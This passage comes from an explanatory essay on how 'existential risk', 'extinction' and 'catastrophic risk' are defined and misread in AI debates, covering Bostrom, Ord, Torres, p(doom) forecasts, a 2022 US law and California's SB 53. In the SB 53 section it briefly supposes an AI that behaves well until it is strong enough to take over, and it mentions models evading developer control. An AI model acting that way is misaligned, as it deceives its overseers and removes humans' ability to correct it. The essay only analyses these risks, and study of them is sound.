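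An epidemiologist could then estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills a tenth of the population, or all of it, without deciding what trillions of unborn people are worth. Reports would separate dangers that are bad on almost any set of values, such as a large asteroid strike, from those that are bad only on a particular idea of humanity's potential, such as slower technological progress. Researchers would ask how much climate change adds to the chance of extinction, including by weakening societies that then face other shocks, instead of whether it "is" an existential risk. The public would also have more say in which risks to run. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord ranked AI as the largest risk of the coming century but recommended research into making it safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. They think citizens should take part in choices like that.

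The separation works best for biological extinction, because people with very different values can agree on whether anyone is still alive. It works less well for permanent dictatorship, which was one of Bostrom's main reasons for wanting a category broader than extinction. A political scientist can estimate how likely such a regime is without judging it, but somebody still has to decide whether it counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp would leave that decision to existential ethics and suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value reject. What researchers study would still depend partly on ethical judgments, but everyone could see where those judgments were made.

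### Are the definitions neutral?

Defenders of the later definitions can reply that these definitions don't assume a particular ethics. Neither Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "expected value" nor Ord's "potential" specifies what is valuable. Even Cremer and Kemp concede that the definitions are neutral in theory.

Ord's "humanity" in *The Precipice* includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans create. He explained that he focused on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He did not mean to leave out the value of other animals, the environment or our successors.

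Because the expected-value definition is neutral about what has value, people can apply it to the slow replacement and reach different conclusions. Someone who thinks that only human lives have value can conclude that the replacement is an existential catastrophe, because it destroys nearly everything of value in the future, while someone who values digital minds just as much can conclude that it is not.

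Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can use the definition until they have decided what is valuable. Ord wanted humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what to do with its potential. But people can't tell whether they are safe from dystopias until they have some idea of which futures are dystopias. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid certain futures, such as a nuclear winter, but they expect much less agreement about others.

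They also think Ord decided some of these questions himself. The last chapter of his book dwells on spreading through space and transforming the species. He also counted a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, though someone who cares most about freedom or equality might disagree. Bostrom's definition at least makes its values visible, while a definition that seems neutral can hide them. These are good reasons to ask anyone who estimates existential risk which futures they counted as losses, but they do not show that the definition itself favours a posthuman future.

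### Does existential risk mean missing a posthuman utopia?

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) writes that existential risk essentially means "any event that would prevent us from establishing a cosmic posthuman utopia". In this utopia, trillions of digital people would live in computer simulations spread across the universe. As Torres argued in *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), it follows that never developing the technologies needed to get there would itself be an existential catastrophe. It also follows that a superintelligent AI is "aligned", in the traditional sense, only if it brings the utopia about. Torres expects that our species would then almost certainly die out. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) described the aim of creating posthumans as a kind of "pro-extinctionism", the view that our species should go extinct.

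From 2009 to 2019, Torres was part of the movement they now criticise. They and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named it "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres can also cite public statements by powerful people. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) recounts an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure and hesitated for some time before saying yes. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one). Many readers took him to mean that AI should replace us, as Torres reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). But neither man was defining existential risk, so the claim about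 its meaning has to rest on texts that define it.

Some of those texts support Torres. In 2002 Bostrom defined three of his four classes of existential risk by what happens to the posthuman future. In 2013 he wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe". Ord similarly wrote that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy".

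Torres goes further by treating this as the meaning of the term. But a virus that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe even for someone who has never heard of posthumans and would dislike them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition doesn't mention technology or utopia, and even Bostrom did not count every posthuman future as a success.

The claim that avoiding existential catastrophe would end our species also depends on a prediction, because posthumans could live alongside ordinary humans. Torres accepts that this is possible, but doubts that *Homo sapiens* would survive for long in a world run by posthumans. Torres may be right, but that is a claim about power, and no definition of existential risk implies it. The texts do support the weaker claim that none of these definitions requires *Homo sapiens* to survive, which is worrying enough for anyone who cares about our species.

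Bioethicist Murilo Vilaça objects that Torres groups together people who want different things. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), he complains that Torres's picture of transhumanists rests on two texts by Bostrom, and that a label such as "pro-extinctionist" may be fair to some members of a group but not to the rest. One of his examples is a paper in which he and a co-author asked whether people facing certain extinction should create artificial successors to preserve some of what is valuable about humans. Torres linked that paper to "digital eugenics", although Vilaça and his co-author wanted successors only as a last resort. Vilaça has a personal stake in the argument, but creating successors because extinction is certain is different from going extinct to make room for them.

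Almost everyone who says "I oppose human extinction" would want to stop a virus that killed every human being and left no successors, so Torres goes too far in calling the statement meaningless unless the speaker explains it. The disagreement begins when there are successors. If the last human being died peacefully among thriving digital minds, one person who fears extinction could think that it had happened, while another could think that humanity had matured. These two people might well vote on opposite sides of a law to keep the Earth under the control of biological humans.

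## How the words are used and misread in public, 2020 to 2026

In everyday English, an existential threat to something is a threat to its existence. A cheaper rival can be an existential threat to a company, and a lost vote can be one for a government. Some people who carry this sense over to "existential risk" misread the term as covering any very serious danger, which is much wider than Bostrom's meaning. Others infer that an existential threat to humanity must be a threat of extinction, which is narrower than his meaning.

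### Too wide and too narrow

In *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Aird complained that people were applying "existential risk" to events that would leave most of humanity's potential intact, or treating it as another name for global catastrophic risk. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, written in support of a Senate bill that preceded a 2022 law, describes pandemics and climate change as "existential threats" to which the United States had responded slowly. Covid-19, the most recent pandemic, killed millions of people but did not come close to ending humanity or ruining its future.

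The narrow use was common in the autumn of 2026. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR on 15 September, covered fears of AI "wiping out humanity". A month later the mathematician Timothy Gowers described x-risk as the risk that AI "could kill us all", and said in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he would use the term only for extinction caused by AI. His readers therefore know what he means, but anyone who repeats a figure from the post without the definition could mislead people. These examples show that both readings are in use, but not how many people hold each.

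Taking "existential risk" to mean only extinction can distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent. Extinction accounts for 3 percentage points, and the other 7 cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of civilisation or can never rebuild it. If a newspaper reports this as a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die, it more than triples the forecast chance of extinction and hides the larger part of the risk. A government that believed the report might pay for vaccines and shelters, which would not help against a regime that nobody could remove.

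The same confusion can distort calculations. Gowers reckoned that lowering x-risk by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives on average, which is correct if x-risk means the death of all eight billion people. But if the invented 10 per cent risk fell by 0.1 points, and each part of it shrank in proportion, the chance of extinction would fall by only 0.03 points. That would save about 2.4 million people from extinction on average.

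Real forecasts can be misread in the same way. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction and lists figures for well-known people, including 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. She doesn't say what question each person was answering, so readers cannot tell whether all the figures are about extinction. She mainly objects that nobody has the data to calculate such a number, which would be true however carefully people defined "doom".

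Shendruk also describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts in AI and forecasting about threats to humanity. In nearly every group, estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ranged from zero to about 75 per cent. Specialists in existential risk had the highest median estimate, 4.75 per cent. Despite the tournament's name, this figure covers only extinction. Comparing it with an estimate of total existential risk would make people seem to disagree even if they held the same views.

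### Saying "extinction"

Aird's remedy was to say "extinction" when one means extinction. The best-known public attempt to do this is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

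The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble explained that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might help. The plain word "extinction" had another advantage, since somebody who rejects Bostrom's hopes for a posthuman future, as Torres does, can still agree that AI should not kill everyone.

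Even so, people soon put the statement back into jargon. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement of the release, expressed hope that it would make "AI x-risk" a more acceptable topic. In Australia, Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* told ABC readers that the signatories saw AI as a potential "existential threat to humanity". The Center's press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future, which a person could believe without expecting human extinction.

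A speaker who predicts "extinction" from AI has to prove more than that AI could wreck the world economy or even bring down civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live all over the world, in very different conditions, and that some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. A virus that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors. The speaker therefore has to explain what would kill the rest, and why nobody could hide, adapt or intervene in time.

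"Extinction" also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Staff at Anthropic faced this problem in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) records two colleagues' replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

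In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), published two days after Coxon's resignation, Sebastian Benthall asked what is similarly bad to human extinction. Benthall, who develops software for modelling how people, firms and states interact, found the phrase "grimly funny".

Marks's phrase roughly puts Greaves's test, that an event must be nearly as bad as extinction, into ordinary English. It is just as vague about how bad the event must be. The bracketed phrase will not suggest a permanent dictatorship to readers who don't already have one in mind.

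Benthall's own answer came from a radio interview in which Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Chickens are a good example because they are nowhere near extinct. There are billions of them, and people decide how nearly all of them live and die.

Benthall argues that extinction and domination need separate analyses. He treats risk as the product of the hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. In an extinction caused by an engineered virus, human lives are exposed, and epidemiologists can help estimate how vulnerable they are. If AI systems came to dominate humanity, people would lose control over their own affairs. To assess this risk, Benthall would look at the history of how some humans have dominated others, and at whether people could cut off the energy and components the machines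 need. A single probability for "extinction or similarly bad outcomes" therefore combines two estimates that rest on almost entirely different evidence.

### Saying "catastrophic"

"Catastrophic" avoids some of these problems. Most people know the word, and a speaker who uses it doesn't have to prove that nobody would survive. Lawmakers can also define it with a numerical threshold, though that threshold can be very low, as two American laws show.

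The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of the worst dangers facing humanity. The Act's definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. "Existential risk" means the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction", and "global catastrophic risk" means the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act gives no figure for deaths or damage. Pielke reports in *Global Existential Risks* that the department has since published its first assessment. The post's title merges the two terms that the Act defines separately.

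Congress thus adopted the narrow reading of "existential", then the wide one a few lines later. The Act has a further category, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Something that could bring down a national power grid might therefore qualify. An earlier Senate bill defined the category more strictly, requiring significant harm to civilisation on a global scale, the destruction of civilisation, or human extinction. The final definition does not mention extinction.

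California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, sets a numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk". It was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Under the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

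The two laws classify the same outcomes very differently:

| Outcome | "Existential risk" in the 2022 Act | "Global catastrophic risk" in the 2022 Act | "Catastrophic risk" in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus designed with expert-level help from an AI model kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI takes permanent control of the world without hurting anyone or damaging property | No | Arguably | No |
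| A chemical attack planned with expert-level help from an AI model kills 60 people | No | No | Yes |

Bostrom and Cirkovic considered an earthquake that killed 10,000 people too small to be a global catastrophe. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 200 times lower. That makes sense for a law meant to make companies report dangers early, since an AI that cannot cause even a small disaster is unlikely to be able to take over the world. This early warning could fail, however, if a capable AI behaved well until it was strong enough to take over. And because the law counts only single incidents, a slow transfer of power to machines might never reach the threshold.

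Some critics also suspect that AI companies prefer the word "catastrophic" because it lets them avoid writing "extinction". That charge is too strong against the companies' leaders, since three of them signed the 2023 statement. Hubinger and Marks used equally plain language in 2026, though in posts on X. But Coxon gives the critics some support, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press while expressing fear in private.

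The charge is more plausible for formal safety reports, where the law now encourages the milder term "catastrophic risk". SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk. It does not require a separate estimate of the chance of extinction, so a company could comply in full without telling the public whether it was worried about 60 deaths or human extinction.

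### Naming each outcome

Another proposal is to stop looking for a single word and say what might happen. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argued that people who exchange these figures are often answering different questions. One may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, another the chance within two hundred years, and a third the chance if someone builds an AI as capable as a human. Shendruk's article makes this sort of mistake about dates when it correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate for "the next decade" but then restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

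One reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* described two people, Alice and Bob, who both think that AI will very probably take power from humans but not kill them. Alice counts this as doom, so she says that her p(doom) is 90 per cent. Bob uses "doom" only to mean that everybody dies, so he says 5 per cent. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humans will probably stay in charge. They actually agree about what is likely to happen but disagree about whether losing power would be acceptable in exchange for having AI, and because of the numbers they gave, they haven't discussed this.

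When one commenter in the discussion objected that disempowerment isn't what "existential" means, another cited Bostrom's definition but doubted that it helped much outside specialist circles. The second commenter thought it was usually better to name the specific outcome, such as human extinction or an AI takeover.

Sienicki and Sienicki do this systematically, with three "endpoints":

- **Human extinction**: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
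- **Irreversible civilisational collapse**: humans may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation.
- **Permanent human disempowerment**: humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, even if people are numerous and prosperous.

They also show why a forecast of catastrophe cannot stand in for a forecast of existential risk. A catastrophe may stop short of all three endpoints, and disempowerment may come about gradually, without any catastrophe. Their calculation therefore has two parts:

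existential risk = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C)

C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints if C happens. If the forecaster from the earlier example puts the chance of C at 20 per cent, Q at 70 per cent and the further chance of gradual disempowerment at 4 per cent, their estimate of existential risk is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.04, or 10 per cent. The same person could truthfully report a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a 10 per cent existential risk and a 3 per cent risk of extinction. The 20 per cent figure is the largest, but it excludes gradual disempowerment.

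Some outcomes have more specific words. The mathematicians Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman have written about "omnicidal" futures, in a paper that Gowers describes as an attempt to classify the ways in which AI might kill us all. "Omnicide" means the killing of everyone, so it would not apply to the peaceful replacement of humans by digital minds over several centuries, which "extinction" can describe.

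Naming each outcome takes more words, though, and the names need definitions too. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that deciding which kinds of influence matter requires value judgements. They also leave open how influence must be shared among humans, which makes Bostrom's world dictatorship hard to classify. If one family used AI to rule everyone else forever, some humans would still steer civilisation, but it would be strange to say that humanity as a whole did.

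A forecaster also cannot add up the three probabilities, because the endpoints can overlap. For instance, a disempowered population might later die out. Anyone who wants to know the chance of at least one endpoint still needs a name for it, and specialists already call it "existential risk."

### What moves people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI people respond to. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to.

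Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for messages about AI.

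Campaigners at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State wrote the study. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, and they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They plan to win support through worries about work and family, then use that support to get rules, such as safety testing before release, that would also guard against the worst outcomes. They concede that such a campaign might achieve nothing more than parental controls on chatbots.

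The survey's summary slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth out of six. The method measures only how messages compare with one another, so a message can come last and still persuade some people. The survey took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, which may have changed how people respond.

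Trippenbach and colleagues compared topics. They did not test whether "existential", "extinction" or "catastrophic" works best in the same warning, which is the main limitation of their results for choosing between the words. The results give campaigners a reason to talk about jobs and children, but anyone who warns about the end of humanity still has to choose a word for it.
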